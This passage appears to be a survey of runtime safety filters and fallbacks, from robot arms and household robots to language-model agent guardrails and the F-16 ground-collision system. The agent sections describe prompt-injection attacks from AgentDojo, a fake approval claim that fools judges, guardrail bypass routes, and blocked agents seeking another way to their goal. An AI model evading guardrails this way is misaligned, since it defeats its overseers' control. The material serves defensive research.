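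The robot's movement takes up most of the stopping time. Detection, decision and communication normally take 0.12 seconds at most, while the robot needs between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop moving. The team's worst-case total is about 1.1 seconds. The standard for placing light curtains assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person could cover about 1.8 metres before the robot stopped, which is more than the shorter side of the work area. If the wireless link used its full permitted delay of 192 milliseconds, the distance would be about 2 metres.

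A harder stop would not necessarily be safer, because the robot may lose its balance if the controller brakes too hard. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but in mid-step it has to put its foot down first.

The team tested communication failures by cutting the link in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve successes are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. After a stop, the robot stays safe only while its balancing software keeps working.

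### Holding still or backing away

Robot arms can usually hold still without falling over, but holding still may not be the best response to a dangerous command. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared four responses in a simulation of an arm carrying objects past a charged battery. A metal object near one terminal is harmless, but one that bridges both can cause a short circuit. The team counted a hazard whenever the object came within 20 millimetres of both terminals at once. They simulated the geometry but not the electricity.

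The controller was OpenVLA, which the RESCUE study used in another version. The filter predicted the object's path over the next three control steps and rejected a command if the object would come too close. It then used one of four fallbacks:

- Holding cancels the commanded movement.
- Retreat moves the object away from the terminals.
- Sampled search goes through a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the rejected command, and takes the first one that passes.
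- Barrier projection calculates a small correction that satisfies a condition like that of a control barrier function.

The table shows the results when the filter rejected commands that would bring the object within 20 millimetres of both terminals. Each row covers 192 runs with matching random seeds.

| Response | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard | Control steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
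| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Holding | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Barrier projection | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding was no safer than retreating, and it cut task completion by two-thirds. The filter overrode ten times as many steps with holding, probably because the controller kept repeating the rejected command. A retreat moves the arm and changes its camera images, so the next command is more likely to be different. In the RESCUE experiments, too, how much an alarm disrupted the task depended heavily on the response to it.

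In a second test, a different version of the controller carried a bowl past the battery, and holding did not reduce the hazard. A hazard occurred in 9.4% of runs both without a filter and with holding, compared with 6.2% for retreat with the same detection rule. Holding does not move the object away from the terminals. The rule in this test triggered the filter only when the bowl would come within 10 millimetres of a terminal, but the hazard zone began 20 millimetres from both terminals, so the bowl could already be in the zone when the filter held it. The hazard count also does not measure how long an object stayed in the zone, so it may understate the danger of holding.

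Sampled search and barrier projection both stay close to the rejected command. This keeps the arm working, but the object also keeps moving along the edge of the forbidden zone, where a small error can carry it across. With one of the other detection rules, sampled search produced hazards in 35.9% of runs, more than with no filter, although that difference may be due to chance. When the team let barrier projection use up more of the remaining margin at each step, the hazard rate rose from 10.9% to 17.7%.

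These results do not contradict the proofs about barrier functions, because the filter predicted only three steps ahead, assumed the object would not rotate, and calculated its corrections approximately. But many filters are designed to change the controller's command as little as possible, and in this experiment the smallest change was not the safest.

The detection rule mattered much less than the fallback. The team tried three rules, including one that kept the object away from each terminal separately. When each rule had a suitable margin and the robot retreated as its fallback, hazards occurred in 1.0% to 1.6% of runs.

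To retreat, the arm needs free space to move into, and the filter needs an accurate estimate of the object's size. When that estimate was typically off by 10 millimetres, the share of runs with a hazard rose from 1.6% to 12.0% under one rule.

The simplest protection was to change where the battery sat. With the terminals at bench height, the arm carried a carton over them but never brought it within 35 millimetres of both. With the battery beside the bowl's route, the bowl never came within 250 millimetres of both terminals, and the arm completed 86.7% of its tasks. When the team moved the battery onto the route, completion without a filter fell to 59.4%, and the best filters still left hazards in 3.1% of runs. Changing the layout is inherently safe design, the first step in ISO's order of safety measures for machinery. In these experiments it was safer than every filter and let the arm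 do more useful work.

### Stopping at an alarm or correcting the controller

When the layout cannot change, designers can still correct the controller. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared correcting the controller with stopping the system at an alarm.

Their monitor checks a barrier certificate, a function B(x) that is never negative, is at least 1 outside the safe region, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions, the probability of ever leaving the safe region from a starting state x₀ is at most B(x₀), so a system that starts where B is 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of leaving. But a certificate learned from data may be wrong, or may become wrong when the machine or its surroundings change.

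The monitor keeps a score M, which starts at 1 and changes at each step:

M_{t+1} = M_t × (1 + λ_t [B(x_{t+1}) − B(x_t)]).

The weight λ_t depends only on past observations. It grows when B has recently been rising, and it is capped so that M cannot become negative. If the certificate is correct, M does not rise on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20, which happens in at most one run in 20 if the certificate is correct. An alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, but it does not predict that the system is about to become unsafe.

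One test system was a simulated oscillator with two state variables. A neural network controlled it, and its learned certificate was wrong from the start. The team ran it 1,000 times from each of 1,000 starting states. They also ran 180 tests of a simulated robot arm with six kinds of fault. "Corrected" in the table means a retrained controller and certificate for the oscillator, and adjusted commands for the arm.

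| Result | No stop | Stop at the alarm | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator: unsafe runs | 42.88% | 22.69% | 0.04% |
| Robot arm: unsafe runs | 46.11% | 10.56% | 0.56% |
| Robot arm: tasks completed | 6.67% | 5.56% | 56.11% |

For the oscillator, stopping prevented just under half of the unsafe runs. In the rest, the system left the safe region before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. Even this result assumes a perfect stop, because the simulation ends the run at the alarm.

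Retraining removed nearly all the unsafe runs. The remaining 0.04% of runs that were unsafe amount to about 400 in a million, and the monitor raised no alarm in any of them. The rate may be higher for new starting states, because the team tested the retrained system on the same sampled states as before.

The robot arm ran π0.5, one of the two models in the RESCUE study, on three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. Some faults rotated the arm's commands by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, and one of these also suppressed small movements. Others pushed the hand with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. When an alarm went off, the robot set its motion command to zero and locked its joints.

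The team corrected for the faults without retraining π0.5. They recorded three extra runs for each fault and task, and used them to estimate how the hand was responding to commands. They then adjusted each new command so that the hand would move as π0.5's original command specified. For example, if a fault rotates every command by 90 degrees, the adjustment rotates it 90 degrees the other way. The recordings came from different starting states than the tests, but the team tested each correction only on the fault it had been fitted to, and it would not help with a sudden new fault.

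Stopping reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, from 12 to 10 out of 180, because the faulty arm rarely finished a task anyway. With the correction, the arm completed 101, still a lower rate than the 26 of 30 it completed without faults. Stopping did not make the arm safer under the 10-newton push, since no run was unsafe even without a stop. The monitor still raised an alarm in 15 of those 30 runs, and completed tasks fell from 12 to 10.

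The timing of the alarm affected both methods. For the arm, the team lowered the threshold early in each run to get earlier alarms. Stopping then left 10.56% of runs unsafe, compared with 22.22% with a constant threshold. The change also raised the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27% of runs, although none occurred in the 30 fault-free runs. Some faults still drove the arm out of the workspace before any alarm, within 35 to 39 control steps (about two seconds).

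Stopping early protects the robot but can leave engineers with too little data to fix the fault. The constant threshold raised alarms later, which gave the team longer recordings from which to work out the correction. The corrected arm then completed 62.22% of its tasks, compared with 56.11% when alarms came earlier. The difference was greatest on the bowl task with rotations of 137 and 180 degrees, where the correction succeeded in 16 of 20 tests with the constant threshold but only one of 20 with early alarms, which came after 23 to 38 steps.

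### When freezing does harm

The arm in that experiment could lock its joints safely because it had a fixed base and carried nothing dangerous. A household robot, however, may be holding a cup of hot tea. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that is delivering a container when someone steps into its path. The robot's usual stop works if the container is empty, but throws the contents towards the person if the container is full.

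A gentler stop could avoid both the collision and the spill, but the robot has to start it sooner. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm stopped in 0.87 seconds and tilted the water by only 5.3 degrees. If both stops began at 1 metre per second and slowed evenly, the arm would travel about 7 centimetres farther in the gentler one. A safety layer therefore needs data on whether the container is full to calculate when to brake.

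Refusing a command can also leave a robot in a dangerous position. If someone cancels a task while the robot is holding a heavy or fragile object, the robot still has to put it down safely. Dropping it could injure someone, and freezing mid-movement could make the robot lose its balance. Similarly, a lamp's cord might be caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot starts to move the lamp and then stops abruptly, the cord may stay taut, with the pitcher close to the edge of the table.

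Tsai and colleagues present these cases as thought experiments, which show how freezing could do harm but not how often it would. Recording how often robots use their fallbacks would be one step towards finding out. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, propose that developers report this rate beside the collision rate. Their system, developed at a Chinese robotics company, tries four fallbacks in order: braking, reversing to an earlier position, looking for a new plan, and asking a person to take over.

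Several versions were each tested in 600 simulated runs. The safety layer in the table relies on a model of the robot and its surroundings. The learned ranking predicts which of several possible actions will work best.

| Version | Tasks completed | Collisions | Robot stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
| Safety layer | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Safety layer, actions chosen at random | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
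| Safety layer and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

The third row shows why collisions alone are a poor measure. A robot that picked its actions at random had fewer than half as many collisions as the unprotected robot, but it completed far fewer tasks and got stuck nearly twice as often. Adding the learned ranking to the safety layer improved all four figures by helping the robot choose better actions. The safety layer's rules about which actions to allow stayed the same.

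Developers can also use the fallback rate to estimate the harm that stopping causes. With the safety layer alone, collisions fell by 14 per 100 runs and the robot used a fallback in 11. This is a clear gain if every fallback is harmless, but if one in ten spilled boiling water on someone, about one person would be scalded per 100 runs, and the collision rate would not include that injury. Developers would therefore also need to record what happens after each fallback. For their proposed tests of household robots, Tsai and colleagues list physical contact, spills, loss of balance and whether the robot needed human help.

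## Experiments with language-model agents whose actions are blocked

A language-model agent acts through tool calls, which are written requests to other programs (tools), such as a mail server or a bank's payment system. The software that runs the agent holds each call until a check called a guardrail returns a verdict, so a blocked call never reaches the tool. The three basic verdicts are to allow the call, block it (a veto) or substitute a different one (a replacement).

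| Proposed action | Allow | Block | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer list to an outside address | The list goes out | No email goes out | The email goes out without the list |
| Pay a supplier's invoice | The money leaves the account | The invoice stays unpaid | The payment joins a queue for approval |
| Delete a project folder | The files disappear | The files stay | The folder moves to a recycle bin |

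Some guardrails also return an explanation so that the agent can try again. The design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) permanently blocks an agent that uses up its retries and sends a person an alert with the full history of the task.

### Stopping compared with steering away

Pandya and colleagues used a simulation to test their objection to refusals. In the main task, a language model steers a car past two round obstacles to the end of a track. The car has no brake, travels at a constant 10 m/s and has a turning radius of 12 m. Every half second, the model reads a description of the car's position and chooses left, straight or right. A run fails if the car hits an obstacle or leaves the track.

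The guardrail, ReGuard, has the three parts of a safety filter. It is built from a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, and is trained by trial and error in the simulator. It learns a version of the reachability value function, which estimates how close to failure the car will come if it takes a given action and then steers as safely as possible. In the driving task, the value also accounts for reaching the end of the track. The monitor and the recovery policy both use these values. The monitor flags a proposed action if its value is negative, and the recovery policy replaces it with the action that has the highest value.

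The team first let each policy steer for whole runs. The "short-sighted" policies in the table learned from judgments of single actions, made either by a controller with access to the exact state or by a language model.

| Policy steering the car | Reached the end | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Short-sighted policy, verdicts from that controller | 81.9% | 16.2% |
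| ReGuard's recovery policy | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted policy, verdicts from a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

They then used ReGuard to guard three Llama models and compared it with a guard that only flags and stops. For that guard, they trained a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, to predict whether the next step would end in failure. The stopping guard had the fewest failures, but its cars completed no more trips than unguarded ones, while ReGuard's cars completed the most.

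The stopping guard's failure rate is low because of how the simulation counts failures. A run ended when the guard raised an alarm, so a car about to hit an obstacle never hit it, and the run counted as neither a failure nor a completed trip. A real car would have kept moving at 10 m/s.

Giving the stopping guard a recovery policy hardly increased the number of completed trips. The team tried both short-sighted policies, including the one that completed 81.9% of trips when it steered throughout, but the monitor raised the alarm too late for any policy to help.

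Suppose the car is heading for the middle of an obstacle with a radius of 10 m. With a turning radius of 12 m, it has to start turning at least 8.4 m from the obstacle's edge. The car covers 5 m per decision. With 9 m to go, the command to continue straight passes the one-step check, because the car will still be 4 m short of it. At the next decision the monitor flags the command, but by then the car can't turn sharply enough to miss the obstacle.

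ReGuard avoids much of this problem by training its monitor together with its recovery policy. The monitor still overestimates what the policy can do, and it recognised only 56% of the actions from which the policy would fail to recover. ReGuard also has no formal guarantee, and its training requires a simulator that reports harm reliably.

In the shopping task, an agent has to bring a cart of up to ten items under a $50 budget, and it can remove at most five items before checkout. The cart starts over budget, so refusing to act does not help. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the small model without safety training succeeded with five, but the comparison is weak because there were only eight carts. In one run, a larger Llama model used up its five removals and left expensive items in the cart.

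In a third task, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The researchers supplied the correct steering choice, so the task tested how well ReGuard could persuade the driver. Failures fell from 54.7% of runs to 25.4%. When the driver did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%.

Newer models have superseded all the models in these experiments, so the failure rates without a guard are weak evidence of how current agents behave. Counting a halted run as safe is a problem with any model.

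### The judge's two kinds of error

Guardrails for email and payments often rely on a judge, a language model that scores how risky each proposed action is. The guardrail blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless actions.

Ray, whose theorem on enforceable rules assumed a judge that is always right, also analysed fallible judges. For a miss rate β, the share of violations that get through, let

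roc(β) = the lowest false-block rate of any rule that misses at most a share β of violations.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best rule a guardrail can use with the information it has is to block an action when that information is sufficiently more likely to come from a violation than from a harmless action. Small miss rates also add up over a long task. If an agent proposes 20 violations and the guardrail has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

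Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack. Of these, 97 were legitimate requests and 35 were attackers' goals. To keep the miss rate below a target δ, the method sorts the scores of n known violations and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)δ, rounded down. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma 2 9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate requests.

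With a target of 5%, the method blocked everything for all 23 judges. Half the violations were reserved for testing, leaving 17 or 18 to set the threshold. With n = 17 violations and δ = 0.05, (n + 1)δ is 0.9, which rounds down to zero, so no score qualifies as a threshold. At this target, the method needs at least 19 known violations to set a threshold that allows anything.

Better information can reduce both kinds of error. Ray built 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, one call was requested by the user and the other by untrusted text that the agent had read. Because the calls are identical, a judge given only the call can do no better than chance. When judges were also given the source of the request, a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked the unauthorised call as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 56.1% for a 3-billion-parameter judge. However, adding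 a short false claim of approval to the text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 judges.

### What the agent does after a block

These error rates describe a fixed set of proposals, but a block can change what the agent proposes next. Ray proves that records of unguarded runs cannot show how large this effect is. Two agents can behave identically without a guardrail and get identical scores from the judge, yet after a block, one might end the task safely while the other proposes a new violation. The unguarded records contain no blocks, so no analysis of them can distinguish the two agents.

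In a toy model of a guardrail, an agent's first proposal gets a high risk score 40% of the time, and 80% of these proposals are violations. The rest get a low score, and 20% of them are violations. If the guardrail allows the first proposal, the task ends. If the guardrail blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, which always gets a low score. But 60% of second proposals are violations if the first had a high score, compared with 2% if it had a low one.

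To keep the risk per task at 5%, a guardrail that stores the first score has to block an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per task, compared with 0.86 for one that uses only the current score and the step number. To find the better rule, the designer has to know how the agent responds to blocks.

Ray then ran a real agent, based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, on AgentDojo tasks. The attacks were instructions hidden in data the agent read. Each version ran 949 times. The two guardrails used different thresholds, so the table does not compare the judges' abilities.

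| Result | No guardrail | 3-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The stricter guardrail stopped most attacks by blocking most of the agent's actions. On office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without protection, it blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. Fewer attacks succeeded with the lighter guardrail, but the drop was not statistically significant. Gemma 2 9B, one of the better judges on the fixed instructions, did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any of the three thresholds tested.

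Ray reran 389 combinations of task and attack with and without each guardrail. With the stricter guardrail, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and five succeeded only with it. With the lighter one, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a guardrail to blocks that led the agent to act differently. Some may reflect ordinary variation between runs, because the unguarded agent fell for 45 attacks in the first experiment and 38 in the second on the same tasks. A blocked agent may look for another way to reach its goal.

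### When a block prevents the effect

A correct verdict is useless if the action can reach the tool some other way. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that every completed sequence of effects obeys a safety rule if four conditions hold:

1. Every effect passes through a checkpoint that can hold it back.
2. The system handles actions one at a time, so each check uses the true record of completed effects.
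3. A mandatory check rejects every action that would break the rule, before the action runs.
4. A rejection, or a failure of the check itself, keeps the action from running.

Each condition can fail in ordinary software. An agent may have a second connection to the mail server that bypasses the guardrail. Two payments that are each within the spending limit may be checked at the same moment, and both may pass even though their total exceeds the limit. A guardrail that lets calls through when its judge times out breaks the fourth condition.

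The proof covers effects, which Ferrando distinguishes from attempts. Suppose a monitor checks the rule "the agent never makes an unapproved request". The first unapproved request breaks this rule permanently, even if the guardrail blocks it. If the guardrail blocks requests whenever the monitor reports a broken rule, it will then refuse every later request, including approved ones. This may be right if the designer wants to abandon the task, but otherwise it leaves the agent unable to finish.

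Resetting the monitor after each rejection is risky because it can also erase the record of which permissions the user has granted or withdrawn. Ferrando solves this by checking whether the pending action is acceptable given what has actually happened. The rejected attempt stays in the audit log but does not count as an effect.

Ferrando tested this with two monitors on an agent that repairs a computer system after an incident and reports on it. One monitor required a recent approval and a recent backup point before any repair, and blocked reports labelled as containing secrets. The other checked the destination and text of each report. The test used seven scripted sequences with a total of 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe. Each monitor alone let two unsafe calls through. Together they blocked all six and allowed all 28 safe calls, including valid requests that followed a rejection.

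A second experiment showed how missing information causes both kinds of error. When the monitor did not record which incident an approval belonged to, it allowed a report on one incident based on approval for another. When it could observe report requests but not approvals, it blocked both legitimate reports. These scripted tests show that the mechanism works but do not measure how often real agents would need it.

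### Intervening early

An alarm can come too late for any good response, so some monitors try to predict danger. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a household agent that turns on a stove and then leaves the kitchen. The paper's monitor describes each moment with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often one combination of facts follows another. For example, when the stove was off and the agent was in the kitchen, the stove was on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases (16.8%).

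These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The monitor uses it to calculate the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. It can either stop the agent or add a warning to its instructions and let it choose again. The table shows results for a simulated household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, which has also been superseded.

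| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent was safer and more productive than stopping it at θ = 0.5. Under the strictest stopping rule, far fewer runs were unsafe, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Stopping also ends the run, as in the driving simulation, so the unsafe count would not include a pan left on a lit stove after the halt. However, the agent can ignore a warning. The Markov chain also comes from runs without interventions, so it may not describe an agent that has just received a warning.

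Wang and colleagues also tested the monitor on a conventional driving system in a simulator. At θ = 0.3 it raised no false alarms, and its longest average warning time before a violation in any scenario was 15.8 seconds. But in three of the seven scenarios the average was under a second, and in one it was 0.01 seconds, which is shorter than the roughly 0.1 seconds the monitor takes to run its calculation. At θ = 0.7 the longest average rose to 38.7 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe run.

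Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor specifically on timing. It can continue, ask the user a question or stop. The training data mark three points in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of risk, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which intervening still prevents harm. During training, the monitor receives these scores:

| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
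|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, rule not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the step that breaks the rule | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| After that step, harm still preventable | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

For example, an agent preparing an authorised report may have to read personal data first, and a guardrail that stops it there would block legitimate work. The third row applies only when the harm can still be prevented later. If the step that breaks the rule is also the last chance to prevent the harm, the last row applies.

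Gu and colleagues evaluated the monitor on 4,033 recorded runs from five benchmarks. The 4-billion-parameter version intervened at the last useful step or the one before in 59% of unsafe runs. It intervened earlier in about 20%, and too late or not at all in 21%. The 8-billion-parameter version failed to intervene in time in 21.7% of unsafe runs and interrupted 25.2% of safe ones. Another monitor, ShieldAgent, missed 4.7% of unsafe runs but interrupted 65.3% of safe ones.

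Even the larger version's false alarms would be a serious burden in ordinary use. If one task in 100 were unsafe, it would catch about 78 unsafe tasks in every 10,000 and interrupt about 2,500 safe ones, or about 32 false alarms for each unsafe task caught. The runs were recordings, so the experiment also does not show what an agent would do after a stop or a question, which is the gap Ray identified.

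### Half-finished tasks and rollback

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and deleting each old copy as it goes. If a guardrail correctly blocks a dangerous command after 6,000 records, neither database is complete. The block prevents one harm, but the partial migration may break every program that needs the full list.

A failed tool, like a blocked action, can leave a task unfinished. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tested a customer-service task in which the refund goes through but the confirmation email fails. A workflow built with LangGraph, a common agent framework, kept the refund but could drop the remaining steps without reporting it, leaving the customer unaware of the refund. The paper's system sent a text message instead.

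Restarting a task can be worse than leaving it unfinished. *Do Not Restart* (2026) considers an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. If a second agent receives only the original request, it may pay the invoice again. The paper's method gives the second agent trusted records of what has already happened, so it can complete only the remaining steps. The paper also warns that an agent working step by step may take an irreversible action before discovering that a later step is impossible. Checking the later steps first can prevent this.

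*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) interrupted web agents based on six models partway through their tasks and added to, revised or withdrew part of the request. The agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions, or failed to reconcile the changes they had already made with what the user now wanted.

Rollback, which restores an earlier state, works well for files and databases that the system controls. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent can request a rollback when its approach is failing. It then resumes from an earlier state with a written lesson about what went wrong, which should make it less likely to repeat the mistake.

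The system has to restore information everywhere it is stored. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that rewinding the conversation did not restore changed files, but restoring saved copies of the system did. It also describes an audit of data that a server had kept to avoid reprocessing the conversation. In 25 of 63 cases, data from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision even though the attempt's text was gone. Rebuilding the stored data fixed every case.

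Rollback cannot undo a sent email or a payment, so the system in *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) delays such actions. It makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages in a queue. When the task is ready, the system checks the whole sequence of actions and either releases everything or discards it. This resembles the edit automata that withhold actions until a sequence obeys the rule, and like them, the system cannot hold back an email if the agent needs the reply to continue.

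Checking the whole task can also reveal violations that no single call shows. In one example, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises it and posts the summary to a team chat. Each call looks reasonable, but together they may leak the key. In 45 risky workflows, Cordon caught every violation before it took effect, while adapted versions of existing defences caught 14. Tasks could also resume after rollback in all 15 checks, although these came from only five scripted sequences.

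Once an action has left the system, the remaining option is compensation, such as a refund for a mistaken charge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can also fail. It also warns against retrying a payment request when the reply goes missing, because the first payment may have gone through. It is safer to treat the payment as uncertain until the bank's records show what happened.

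## Service records of automatic ground-collision avoidance and emergency braking

Two safety systems that act at the last moment have been in routine use for years, one that pulls F-16 fighter jets out of dives and one that brakes passenger cars. Their records are the best field evidence that late intervention can save lives.

### How the F-16 system works

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out after a tight turn drained the blood from their heads. According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

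Earlier collision-avoidance systems relied mainly on warnings, which did not prevent enough of these crashes. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warning systems are prone to false alarms, which make people trust them less. A warning also works only if the pilot is conscious, understands it and makes the right manoeuvre.

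The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on the F-16 in September 2014, flies the recovery itself:

1. It uses the aircraft's position and a digital terrain map to work out the height of the ground ahead.
2. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now.
3. It compares that path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other as the limit approaches.
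4. When the path touches the buffered terrain, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
5. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance is a safety filter whose monitor checks whether the fallback would still succeed. The fallback is always the same manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it in advance.

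Hobbs and colleagues describe how an automatic ground-collision avoidance system rescued a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The cockpit warning sounded and the instructor shouted over the radio three times. The system took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

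The difficult part of the design was deciding when the system should act. Earlier systems measured danger by height above the ground, but the height a pilot needs to recover depends on the dive. The table gives figures for an aircraft flying at a constant 200 m/s (about 390 knots) over flat ground, with its wings already level.

| Dive angle | Height lost in a 5 g pull-up | Time left to act when a warning sounds at 500 m |
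|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 14 s |
| 30° | 134 m | 3.7 s |
| 60° | 480 m | 0.1 s |

A warning at 500 metres is barely in time for the steepest dive and far too early for the shallowest, so the designers of Auto GCAS measured time instead of distance. They defined "time available" as zero at the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which helped the researchers identify pull-ups that had come earlier or later than the pilot intended.

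The study produced a limit of 1.5 seconds for nuisance interventions. If the system acts with less time available than that, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention does not count as a nuisance. That is about 260 metres of height in the 60° dive but only 52 metres in the 10° dive. Any allowance for errors in the map, the navigation or the predicted recovery has to fit within that margin.

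### Why avoiding a collision comes last

Auto GCAS has three design rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the mission, and avoid collisions. This order looks odd for a collision-avoidance system. Most safety filters in the research literature prioritize safety over staying close to the main controller's command.

The first rule covers harm the system itself might cause. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a navigation failure that makes the system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed. It also does not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre, or when the aircraft's nose is pointing too far above its direction of travel. The pilot can interrupt any recovery.

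The second rule prevents the system from acting during landings and limits how early it can act at other times. If engineers want a larger buffer to allow for a poor map, but it would cause recoveries that pilots consider premature, they have to shrink it and lose some protection. Pilots can choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low-level flying, or turn the system off.

Pilots' ability to turn the system off explains much of the ranking. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. Suppose one design prevents 98% of ground collisions and pilots always leave it on, while another prevents all of them while it is on but annoys pilots into turning it off for a tenth of their flying. If the danger is the same throughout, the second design prevents only 90% of collisions and saves fewer lives than the first.

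The same ranking would be wrong for lift doors. Hobbs and colleagues note that doors that fail to detect a person can injure someone, while doors that reopen needlessly only slightly inconvenience passengers, who can usually take the stairs. Interrupting a fighter pilot in combat may do much more harm than reopening a lift door.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system earned their trust more by avoiding false alarms than by anything else. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre because it matched their training. A more complicated manoeuvre might have saved a little height in some dives, but pilots would have found it harder to predict.

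### The F-16 record

Engineers tested the ground-collision avoidance system on 103 flights before it entered service. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. That record is statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560 under the test conditions. It does not establish how often the system would act unnecessarily in years of ordinary flying.

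The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The laboratory's earlier count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. The manufacturer's figure is slightly higher. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, as quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* on 2 December 2026. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports three F-22s saved.

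Each save is fairly strong evidence that the system prevented a crash, because it acts only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. If it acted ten seconds before impact, many of its "saves" would be dives the pilot was about to pull out of anyway.

The share of crashes the system prevents is harder to determine. Fabara, of the Air Force's 412th Test Wing, reports 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. That is about 2.6 crashes a year. At that rate, a system that prevented 98% of them would have saved about 31 aircraft in its first 12 years, compared with the manufacturer's count of 12. Not every F-16 had the system, the amount and type of flying may have changed, and the count may omit some saves, so the difference of 19 does not mean that the system missed 19 crashes.

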